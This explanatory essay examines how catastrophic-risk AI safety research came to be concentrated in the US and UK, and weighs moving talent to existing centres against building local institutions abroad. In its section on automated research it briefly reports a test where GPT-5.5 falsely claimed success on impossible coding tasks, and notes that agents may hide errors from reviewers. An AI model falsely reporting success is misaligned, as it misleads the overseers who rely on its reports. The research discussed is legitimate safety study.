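# Building AI safety research capacity outside the United States and United Kingdom: funding, talent and local priorities

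## How work on catastrophic AI risk came to be concentrated in two countries

AI safety research is technical and policy research that aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test what models can do, study their internal workings and look for ways to make them behave reliably, while policy researchers work on laws, standards and agreements between states. Part of the field deals with catastrophic risk, the risk of harm to a whole society or to all of humanity. For instance, people might lose control of very capable AI systems, or a group might use them for mass killing. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

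Most of the best-known organisations that study catastrophic risk from AI are in the United States or the United Kingdom, and so are most of the donors, companies and government bodies that fund the work. This arrangement is about twenty years old. Whether other countries could or should build something similar depends partly on how it came about.

People disagree about what counts as AI safety, and the definition affects how geographically concentrated the field appears. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the simplest account, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this account doesn't fit how people in the field think and talk. Many countries have AI safety researchers if a study of biased lending software counts, but far fewer do if only work on catastrophic risk counts.

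A place has research capacity when it can keep producing research year after year. That requires money, people with the right training, and institutions that continue to employ them when a single grant ends. It also requires access to computing and AI models, since some experiments involve running or altering a large model, rather than chatting with it through a website. Having one of these does not make up for lacking another. If a country trains good researchers but has nowhere to employ them, most will end up working abroad.

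Countries outside the United States and United Kingdom face different shortages. Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and Australia are rich, with strong universities and public research budgets. A professor in Montreal or Tokyo who wants to study loss of control over AI may lack colleagues and funders interested in the subject, but the basic research infrastructure is already there. Low- and middle-income countries, as the World Bank classifies them by national income, can lack more basic resources. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes universities without advanced computing, current curricula or specialised teachers, and companies in richer countries that outbid local employers for the graduates these universities do produce. It also reports that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and that the share is 37% in Africa,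 compared with 67% worldwide.

Okolo and Raji's chapter covers AI research and governance in general, not catastrophic risk, and readers can infer little about any particular engineer from averages of this kind. The chapter lists Bangalore, São Paulo, Johannesburg and Lagos among emerging AI hubs. A strong graduate in Bangalore may have a fast internet connection and an excellent degree and still find no local employer who will pay for work on catastrophic risk. China fits neither group because it has its own leading companies, computing resources and large research establishment.

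### From Oxford and Berkeley to the AI companies

The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford University in 2005, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, James Martin gave the university more than £70 million that year, and a small portion of it started the institute. Ordinary academic funders would probably not have supported it. Sandberg (2024) explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that they like topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and the institute had none of these. Sandberg worked there and warns that his history is not unbiased. By his account, the institute began with a three-year term, and in its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director, who took on less relevant projects to bring in money.

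Artificial intelligence was at first one of the institute's several interests. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. One of the conference speakers was Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, so the Oxford philosophers and the founder of what became London's leading AI company knew each other before either had much influence. On this account, work on catastrophic AI risk in Britain began with one donor's enthusiasm and one philosopher's persuasiveness, and owed little to Oxford's strength in computer science.

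Work on AI risk in California developed alongside the work in Oxford. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later settled in Berkeley. He spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. A group blog that the Oxford institute started in 2006 helped give rise, according to Sandberg, to LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the keynote at an Oxford conference in 2013 and founded a research centre on AI safety at his own university in 2016.

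Many of the people involved shared the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Ahmed and colleagues, treats these overlapping circles as a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly observes that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

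Work on catastrophic AI risk spread through friendships, fellowships and grants. Academic subjects usually spread through university departments, which nearly every country has, along with a public body that funds them. Anyone with an internet connection could read the field's forums, but the mentors and jobs were in a handful of places.

Funding was concentrated in these two countries too. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose funds come chiefly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Field-building projects, such as courses, fellowships and local groups, bring people into a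 research field and support them. The examples 80,000 Hours gives include a student team at Harvard, the shared office spaces Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, and the MATS research fellowship, which Stanford students started as a part-time project. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, does field-building itself, so it has a stake in the finding, and the survey covers only people who entered the field. Still, if many people enter the field because of a nearby programme, the places that had the first programmes would go on supplying recruits.

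AI companies then reinforced this concentration more than any donor could have. Less than a decade ago, according to Transformer, a university laboratory could afford to train a language model because it needed only a handful of graphics chips. Since OpenAI's breakthroughs in 2018, leading models have become too expensive for universities to train. Companies produced 55% of notable AI models, according to figures cited by Okolo and Raji, and the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco employ safety researchers who can work on models before release. Few other cities offer researchers the same access.

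Governments were the last to get involved. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies test models, and the British institute also publishes a good deal of research. Its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers at one major machine-learning conference. Other governments have since created institutes, with varying names and powers.

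The field no longer depended on the Future of Humanity Institute, its first home, by the time the institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the closing statement, in which the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy. 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* reported that the faculty had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute's past funders included Elon Musk and the European Research Council, but it failed because it lacked a secure place in its university. The work continued in Britain, which still had DeepMind and the government institute.

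Effective altruism and its donors explain only part of this concentration. Research on bias in AI systems, a neighbouring field with different founders and funders, is also concentrated. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts papers by the country of the first author and finds that 337, or 48.7%, came from the United States. China follows with 51, the United Kingdom with 47, Germany with 39 and India with 20. On a scale where 0 means that all 52 contributing countries publish equally and 1 means that a single country publishes everything, the distribution scores 0.78. American universities and companies dominate much AI research, whatever its subject. The history of the Oxford and Berkeley institutes helps explain why catastrophic risk became a subject of research there, and why Britain matters more to the field than Germany does.

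### What the counts by country measure

The fullest count by country is of articles from 2019 to 2024. It comes from the *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. The last column below shows how many of the articles were highly cited.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
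| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | outside the top ten |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | outside the top ten |
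| Singapore | outside the top ten | – | – | 165 |

Britain ranks only fourth in the count of AI safety articles, barely ahead of India, mostly because the count defines AI safety very broadly. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains this definition and describes how the project trained a machine-learning model to find matching articles in a huge collection of scholarly work. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* puts the collection at 260 million articles and confirms that the Georgetown team chose to include more than existential risk. The classifier makes mistakes, and the Observatory calls the numbers estimates.

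The count leaves out articles without an English title and abstract, including those that appeared only in Chinese, and research that companies do not publish. A fair amount of work on catastrophic risk appears in forum posts and in reports on organisations' own websites, which scholarly databases seldom include. An article counts for every country in which one of its authors has an affiliation, regardless of nationality, so an Indian researcher at Stanford adds to the American total.

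Subject to those limits, India's output grew almost sixteenfold in five years, but only about 4% of its articles are highly cited, compared with roughly 14% of American and 13% of British ones. The recency of the Indian articles cannot explain the difference, because the Observatory selects highly cited articles separately for each year of publication. Lower quality is one possible reason. Another is that citations also depend on reputation and personal contacts, and a new author in Kanpur has less of both than one at Carnegie Mellon. Singapore, by contrast, is outside the top ten by total articles but seventh by highly cited articles.

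Different editions of this count are not reliably comparable. The American share of highly cited articles was 58% in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 44% in the next edition and 30% in the current one. In the middle edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 had American authors, or about 13,500. The current edition counts only 11,829 for a period one year later, although American output grew over those years. The data or the classifier must have changed, and the fall in the American share may come largely from that.

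Nobody has published a reliable count by country of the people working on catastrophic AI risk. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, but it doesn't break these totals down by country. Even the 2025 total is uncertain. According to the same page, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now work full time in AI safety. Either most people in the field have taken a BlueDot course, or the field has grown very fast since 2025, or the two figures define AI safety roles differently.

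The usual way to make such a total is to list organisations and estimate the staff of each. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes one attempt, a map of the whole field made for MATS over several weeks in the spring of 2026, almost entirely from public information. The author expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. The map showed some people in senior positions at three or four organisations and missed contractors, including the author. For charities that work on pandemics and climate as well as AI, the author had to guess what fraction to count. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network through which Chinese institutions take part in international discussions of AI risk, has no staff of its own, so a headcount would record it as zero.

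A few counting errors hardly matter in a worldwide total of a thousand AI safety researchers, but they would matter a great deal in a total for Kenya or Chile. When *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) appeared, a reader checked the five people listed on the relevant page of one Cambridge centre. One was already in the count for another institute, and another did not seem to work on safety. Lists of organisations are also biased towards groups that use the phrase "AI safety" in English. They leave out a university team in Brazil that studies the reliability of models under some other name, or a professor who does the work within an ordinary computer science department.

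Directories of organisations record countries, but they are informal. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 organisations in 16 countries and, according to its notes, includes one French entry only because a user asked for it. The claim that work on catastrophic risk is concentrated in two countries therefore rests on the field's history and on where the main employers and donors are. That is good evidence for the general picture, but it isn't enough to estimate a percentage or to tell whether the share of other countries has risen.

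### Low- and middle-income countries since 2022

The best account of how the field's fortunes looked from outside its centres is by Renan Araújo, a Brazilian who worked on Condor Camp, a project that looked for Brazilian university students interested in existential risk. He wrote it in 2023 as a rough first draft, drawing on his own experience and conversations with dozens of people who ran similar projects. It covers low- and middle-income countries, by which he meant developing countries with practically no AI safety field of their own, and he warned that he was grouping very different places together. He divided the period into three phases.

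In the growth phase, up to November 2022, money was easy to get, especially for experiments, and many projects in poorer countries counted as experiments. Smart generalists with little knowledge of AI could start these projects. They usually presented AI as one of several threats to future generations, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which was poorly received in countries with urgent problems of their own. Organisers learned to explain instead how a rare disaster can wreck ordinary development, as COVID-19 had done to schooling and health care. Araújo thought the main gains of these years were information about what works, some talented people, and an audience that had at least heard of the subject.

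The crisis phase began when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the Future Fund, which dissolved after less than a year of making grants for AI safety and related causes. Other grant-makers became slower and more wary for a time, so projects that had never taken FTX money suffered as well. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment among prominent people in the movement made matters worse. Araújo heard of professors in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned students that work on AI safety resembled a doomsday cult.

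He argued that the shock was harder on people in poorer countries because more of them help pay their family's bills and feel they have few chances at a career. Some projects received money months later, but by then the people meant to run them had taken other jobs or no longer wanted the uncertainty. Others used the pause to study and prepare, and he singled out organisers in India for doing this well.

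Araújo thought that experimental projects suffered most, but he called this a naive guess and did not list the projects that closed. His account is still plausible, and it is consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' judgement that the community as a whole was "still going strong" after the Future Fund's end. Organisations in Berkeley and London had other donors and a job market nearby, whereas a new group in São Paulo or Delhi might have had only one grant.

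The third phase, of mainstream attention, began in March 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter on AI risk. Brazil's national news covered extreme scenarios. People found it easier to justify a career change to their families, and Open Philanthropy resumed its grants but held projects to a higher standard. Condor Camp shifted its focus from existential risk in general towards AI. Araújo welcomed the attention and advised newcomers to start small.

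His account stops in 2023, and some of it is out of date. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024), which drew on more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field, reported that funding had become even more concentrated under Open Philanthropy after FTX collapsed. Donors had less to give, while there was much more to fund. A project in a poorer country that failed to convince one foundation therefore had few others to try. By the spring of 2026, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* expected a "flood" of new funding.

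The supply of beginners has changed even more. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than the number of people it estimated were working in the whole field a few years earlier. Todd had already suggested that the shortage had moved from recruits to people who can mentor and manage them. MATS came to the same conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. Organisers now have to worry about who will supervise the people they recruit, whereas Araújo's organisers worried about whether anyone would listen to them.

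### Three positions

One position is that the work should stay where the field already is, because experienced mentors are scarce and a talented person from Lagos or Hyderabad will learn fastest by joining them. A second is that other countries should have their own institutions to study the same catastrophic risks, so that able people do not have to emigrate and the field does not depend on two governments and a few donors. A third is that each region's research agenda should follow from what it most needs from AI safety, which may be models that behave safely in its own languages or rules that suit its own institutions. Okolo and Raji are closest to this third view, though they write about AI governance in general.

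People who hold these positions disagree about facts as well as values, including whether the present system misses talented people or only takes a little longer to find them, and whether more money would produce good research in places with few senior researchers. Some of the money cannot easily cross borders because countries such as India restrict foreign donations. It is also unclear how useful one country's findings are in another, and how far governments outside the United States and United Kingdom will pay for this research or insist on directing it.

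## The case for keeping research where the field already is

A donor could pay for a talented graduate in Hyderabad or Lagos to spend a year in Berkeley or London, or put the same money towards a new research group in the graduate's own city. People who prefer to pay for the move make four claims. Researchers learn most from experts who work near them. Few people can supervise research on catastrophic risk, and most of them work for the existing organisations. The most useful research needs contact with the companies that build the leading models. A new institution takes years to become good, and the important decisions about advanced AI may be made before then.

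If these claims are true, a new group elsewhere would train people later and less well than they could have been trained in Berkeley. Each claim can be tested in some way, though the evidence on having experts nearby comes from other fields.

### What a newcomer gets in Berkeley or London

The MATS fellowship shows what the centres can offer. Its twelve-week summer 2026 programme offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager. About three quarters of fellows receive a funded extension of six to twelve months. The mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British AI Security Institute and similar organisations. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so supervision is close to one-to-one. A new group in a city with no senior researchers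 could offer the same stipend but would struggle to find comparable mentors.

By MATS's own count, 80% of fellows who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security. But MATS chooses its fellows carefully, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and only 4.3% in summer 2025. Many people who can pass that selection might have found a job in the field anyway, so the 80% figure may overstate the programme's effect.

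Seasoned managers are so scarce, according to 80,000 Hours, that experienced staff sometimes manage others because nobody else can. The shortage also affects hiring, because an organisation with no time to train recruits wants people who need little supervision and relies heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. A researcher in Nairobi may do equally good work but not know any such colleague. Three months in Berkeley would give that researcher a reference as well as some training.

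It is less clear that willing mentors are scarce. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme. Perhaps most of the others were not good enough. But if MATS ran out of places, some of the mentors it rejected could supervise people in other countries by video. MATS already lets fellows work remotely if their mentor prefers it.

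### Inventors in technology clusters

Economists often use patent counts to study whether people do better work near others in their field. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors in the United States, where the ten largest computer science clusters hold 69% of inventors in that field. He found that inventors who move to a city with a large cluster in their own field go on to produce more and better patents. His main analysis controls for lasting differences between inventors, so the result does not simply reflect more gifted inventors living in larger clusters.

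The effect is modest even in the original results. Moretti estimates the elasticity of patents per inventor with respect to cluster size at 0.0676, so doubling the size of a cluster goes with about 5% more patents per inventor. A cluster a hundred times as large would have about 37% more, if the relation held over such a wide range.

The link between cluster size and inventors' productivity may not be causal. Promising inventors might choose large clusters just as their careers take off, or a local subsidy might both attract inventors and pay for patents. Moretti used two further tests to rule out these explanations, but Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, found errors in both.

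One test followed inventors before and after they moved between cities, but it left out how the move changed the size of their cluster. When Wiebe included this change, he found no effect. The data may misclassify some moves, which could hide a real effect, so his result doesn't prove that clusters make no difference. The other test used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict a cluster's growth. The code didn't sort the data by city first, so it subtracted one city's figure from another's. With the code corrected, the estimate is no longer statistically significant.

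The American Economic Review published both Moretti's article and the comment. Wiebe lists eight lesser problems in his own account, *Moretti replication published in AER*. After one correction, patents from larger clusters are of lower quality, as measured by citations. Another correction helps the case for concentration, because the link between cluster size and the number of patents becomes much stronger in the largest clusters. He advises readers, "don't update too much on this paper". Coefficient Giving had hired him to extend the article because it was the main evidence on clusters behind the foundation's housing policy grants.

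A newer study, *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026), examines how local inventors are affected when a top inventor arrives, meaning someone in the top 5% by patents over the previous ten years. It covers 9,178 such moves within the United States between 1977 and 2009. Since top inventors may choose places that are already doing well, Murata and Nakajima used differences in state income tax to predict who would move where. High taxes in New Jersey may push an inventor towards California, for instance, but should not otherwise affect how many patents Californians file. One extra arrival raised the patent output of local inventors by 6%. The gain was 4% for locals who had never shared an employer or a patent with the newcomer, so some of the benefit apparently spread without any formal tie.

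This finding supports the idea that nearby experts matter, but the gains went to the people who were already there. It therefore supports sending an experienced researcher to São Paulo as much as bringing a Brazilian student to Berkeley. The finding is also new, and corrections can take years. Wiebe's corrections to Moretti's article appeared in the same journal about five years after the article did.

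### Mathematicians who emigrated

The best evidence on people who cross borders comes from mathematics. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) covers about 2,200 people who won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. It records where each medallist worked in 2016 and how much each had published in mathematics by 2017, giving more weight to often-cited papers. It adjusts for each medallist's country, year and Olympiad score, so it compares people who had seemed about equally gifted as teenagers.

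The table converts their estimates into multiples of the output of medallists who stayed at home. The last column covers invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honour that 0.8% of those who stayed received.

| Where the medallist went | Citation-weighted output, compared with staying | Added chance of speaking at the Congress |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.2 times | 5.2 percentage points |
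| United Kingdom | 2.8 times | 0.7 points, not statistically significant |
| Other countries | 3.2 times | 1.0 point, not statistically significant |

The United States has a very large advantage over other destinations, but Britain does not, so these results offer little reason to send a student to London instead of Paris or Toronto.

*Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), the published version, adds that most of the difference arises among academics, who are more productive in the United States than at home, and less of it comes from differences in who becomes an academic. The article's rough estimate is that removing the constraints on migration could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by up to 50%. The 2021 version estimated 42%, assuming that moving caused the whole difference in productivity.

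That assumption is doubtful. Two students with the same Olympiad score may differ in ambition, and the more ambitious one is more likely to emigrate. Success can also come before the move. If Princeton hires a mathematician at forty after brilliant work in Budapest, all her Hungarian papers count towards the emigrants' total. The researchers also could trace only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed at home. Active mathematicians are easy to find online, so the untraced group probably includes many people who gave up research, which makes staying at home look worse than it is. The true effect of moving is probably well below fivefold, but it would be surprising if there were none, since earlier studies of foreign doctoral students in the United States also found gains.

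It is hard to say how far these findings apply to AI safety. Patents cover inventions that companies want to own, and the data end before 2010, when working with someone at a distance was harder. Safety researchers put much of their work online immediately, so a student in Santiago can read it as soon as a student in Berkeley can. But location still seems to matter in mathematics, where researchers also publish openly and need almost no equipment. Mathematicians may learn from colleagues which problems are worth years of effort, and newcomers to AI safety need to learn this too. There is also reason to expect location to matter more in safety research than in mathematics, because anyone can check a published theorem but studying a model before its release requires the company's permission.

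### What outsiders can do without leaving home

A recent experiment gives some idea of how much work requires that permission. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a language model. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model on one graphics chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

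A competent team almost anywhere could do most of this work. The small models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, and the code is public. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at about $4 an hour each. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus chip rental. Human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour, so the same sum would buy less than seven hours of one person's time. The resulting methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained.

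Only people at Anthropic could have run the last part of the study, in which the researchers gave an agent an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of the company's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the agent had raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Researchers in other countries can find promising methods on open models, but they depend on someone in San Francisco or London to try those methods on the leading models. Personal contacts presumably help with that, which is a reason to spend some time in one of those cities, but hardly a reason for everyone to live there.

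### Short timelines and automated research

The Future of Humanity Institute took six years to hire its first technical AI safety researchers, although it had a rich donor and Oxford's reputation from the start. It was not set up to do technical AI research, so a more focused institute might move faster. At the same pace, though, a group founded in Nairobi in 2027 would start technical work in 2033.

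Whether that is too late depends on how fast AI develops. Forecasts of when AI systems will outperform human experts at most kinds of work range from a few years to several decades. A donor who is confident in the early dates should support people who can contribute now. But if she gives the early dates a one-in-three chance, there is still a two-in-three chance that the new institute will have time to become useful. To reject it as too slow, she would have to believe that extra research is worth far more if advanced AI arrives soon, perhaps because there will be so little of it.

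Short timelines are also a reason to avoid slow routes to working abroad. A doctorate abroad can take five years, while three engineers in Bangalore with a modest computing budget can begin experiments this month. Short timelines are the strongest argument against setting up large institutes that need buildings, senior hires and government approval.

Automation might weaken the case for training junior researchers anywhere. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents performed no differently when given a human idea to start from.

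The comparison favoured the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. The agents also worked on problems with a clear score. Even so, many newcomers start with similar projects, in which they take a known failure, try a known kind of fix and measure the result. If software can do that for $4 an hour, there is less reason to train hundreds of people to do it in Delhi or to bring them to Berkeley. Money for computing and access to unreleased models would matter more, and the existing centres have more of both.

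Other parts of safety research are much harder to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the British AI Security Institute, identifies a risk in tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is unreliable. Deciding whether a new model is safe is one such task, because someone must judge what laboratory tests imply about behaviour in the real world, and how much weight to give ten reassuring results that may all share the same flaw. AI agents trained to win human approval may make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper cites a test with impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

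On that view, the field will still need people with good judgement, and it must train beginners to get them. It may also need reviewers who do not all think alike. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human researchers share biases, which makes their errors harder to spot when someone combines the evidence. They do not discuss geography, but a field whose members all trained with the same hundred mentors seems especially prone to this problem.

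### Araújo's warnings

Renan Araújo supported field-building in poorer countries but warned in 2023 that it could do harm. People who would rather keep the work in the existing centres can draw on his warnings.

Araújo feared that amateurish efforts would "poison the well". A minister or professor who has one frustrating meeting with an AI safety group may turn to another interest group and never come back. In 80,000 Hours' experience, however, people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad introduction, and even a mediocre one often makes them curious, although it admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. This is more reassuring about students, who can look up better material on their own, than about officials. In a country with only one AI safety group, people judge the field by that group. Araújo recommended starting with something small, such as a study group for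 a few colleagues, and not approaching ministers until more experienced people had reviewed and approved the work.

Another fear was that field-building would supply workers to companies that make AI more capable. Araújo had met people who were persuaded by the arguments about risk, left a poorer country for a fellowship abroad, and ended up doing capabilities research at an AI company. At least three people at one effective altruism conference told him they wanted to work on AI apps. These are anecdotes, and the people who went into capabilities research had already emigrated. The companies most likely to hire them are in the same cities as the fellowships, so the concern applies at least as strongly to a plan that moves people to San Francisco. Araújo also accepted that accidentally helping AI developers mattered less by 2023 than before, when far fewer people were paying attention to AI.

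He also worried that a campaign about AI's power could encourage governments to build more of it, because many developing countries see AI mainly as something they must catch up with. A group that teaches students to test models is less likely to have this effect than one that lobbies a ministry.

His third main objection was that the most talented people would find opportunities abroad anyway, so a local programme would change little. The Olympiad data suggest otherwise. In a 2019 survey of 610 recent participants, Agarwal and colleagues found that 66% of those from developing countries would have liked to study in the United States, but only 25% did. Olympiad participants are among the easiest talented teenagers in the world to identify, because they have international scores. If most of them do not reach their preferred country, an able programmer with no medal can hardly count on doing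 so. The survey covers undergraduate study rather than research fellowships, so the results of Indian training programmes are more direct evidence on this point. The objection would also apply to a fellowship in Berkeley, which would add little if the best people always found opportunities anyway.

Finally, Araújo worried that more recruits would mean more weak research. He mentioned one well-informed person who thought candidates for safety teams had not improved in years. But MATS has since reported that its own fellows' coding scores and mentor ratings have gone up. That may only show that MATS can now choose from a much larger pool, but field-building is meant to produce a larger pool.

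### Visas

The advantages of Berkeley and London don't help researchers who can't enter the US or UK. MATS accepts applicants of every nationality and offered immigration support for the Berkeley office in its autumn 2026 programme. About half of its fellows are international, but that figure doesn't show how many applicants were refused a visa or how many people never applied because they expected a refusal. Remote fellowships avoid the visa problem, but fellows lose the closeness to other researchers that was the reason to move.

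Access to the United States can change quickly. Student visas fell by 70% between fiscal years 2019 and 2020, according to Agarwal and colleagues, as the pandemic and new restrictions took hold. In September 2020 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a rule that would have made long courses of study harder and more expensive for foreigners. Someone planning a doctorate followed by a research job has to guess the policies of at least two administrations.

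In the Olympiad survey, money was a bigger obstacle than immigration policy. Among participants from developing countries, 57% called tuition or living costs a very important reason for not applying to American universities. Only 11–15% of respondents said the same of the immigration climate. But a fellowship such as MATS pays and houses its participants, so once a candidate has an offer, getting a visa is still an obstacle while cost mostly isn't. The survey also asked about undergraduate study in 2019, whereas a long-term research job requires permission to work.

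The researchers estimated from the same survey that if the United States closed its borders to these students, the share studying in their home countries would rise from about half to 71%. Most of those bound for America had no offer from a third country, so they would stay home and depend on institutions there for any training.

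## The case for local institutions working on the same risks

Researchers who can't get to Berkeley or London could still work on catastrophic risk if an employer nearby hired them. People who favour building institutions elsewhere want such employers in cities like Buenos Aires and Cape Town, working on the same problems as the existing centres. These include loss of control and dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They also include oversight, which means finding ways for people to check the work of AI systems that are faster or more capable than they are.

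### The reasons and the evidence for them

The best-supported reason is that many able people cannot or will not move, as the Olympiad survey and Araújo's account both suggest. Those who stay may not do good safety research, but they will rarely have the chance to show whether they can if the field is confined to two countries.

Lower costs are also fairly easy to document. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the full cost of a three-month programme in Cape Town at about $20,500 per fellow, including stipend, housing, meals and research managers. The MATS stipend and computing budget alone come to $27,000 for twelve weeks. Much of the difference is computing, which makes up only about $400, or 2%, of the Cape Town budget. Salaries are lower too. *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, an appeal by the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub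 (BAISH), prices a senior full-time organiser at $3,000 a month, so the $15,000 that MATS gives a trainee would employ that organiser for five months.

However, the Cape Town budget has no line for mentors, who work for universities and companies in other countries. A programme that had to pay experienced supervisors to live in Cape Town would lose part of its cost advantage.

Supporters also argue that researchers who all live in a few places share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues made a similar general point about human reviewers. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave a specific example in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a panel discussion. Criminal networks in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia run scam centres with hundreds of thousands of workers. Kraprayoon argued that people who test whether a model makes cybercrime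 easier need to know how these criminals operate and which AI tools they are likely to adopt. An evaluator in London might otherwise test a model on attacks that few real criminals would attempt. The argument is plausible, but showing how much regional experts add would require comparing evaluations done with and without them.

The claim that governments listen to experts from their own country has the weakest evidence. BAISH plans a think tank to advise Argentine politicians, and AI Safety México recruited at least one judge from the Jalisco state government for a research competition, but neither shows that governments take the groups' advice. No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute, though two Brazilian think tanks have proposed a design for one. Britain's government has made more visible use of the Cape Town group than any other government has, including South Africa's.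 The group's founder, Leo Hyams, led a team that completed four paid tasks for the British AI Security Institute, which later gave the group a research grant.

A local laboratory would still depend on foreign companies for access to leading models. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program told the Brookings panel that these companies alone decide which parts of a model to release and, in some cases, to whom. She expected African researchers to lose out as leading countries come to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security.

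### Three postures in Latin America

In 2026 a Brazilian researcher published a map of work on catastrophic AI risk in Latin America, dividing it into three approaches. People who "fit in" join the laboratories, fellowships and think tanks of richer countries. People who "build parallel" want the region to have its own models, computing and expertise, because they think nobody can shape what they do not possess. People who "reshape" adapt foreign methods to the region and try to change the worldwide agenda with the results. The researcher prefers the third approach and compares it to *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, the term Brazilian modernists of the 1920s used for devouring foreign culture and making something of their own from it, instead of the usual choice of imitating or rejecting it.

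Building in parallel can have little to do with safety. The author's clearest example is LatamGPT, an open language model coordinated by CENIA, a Chilean AI centre, and trained on regional texts in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. The author could find no systematic safety evaluations of it.

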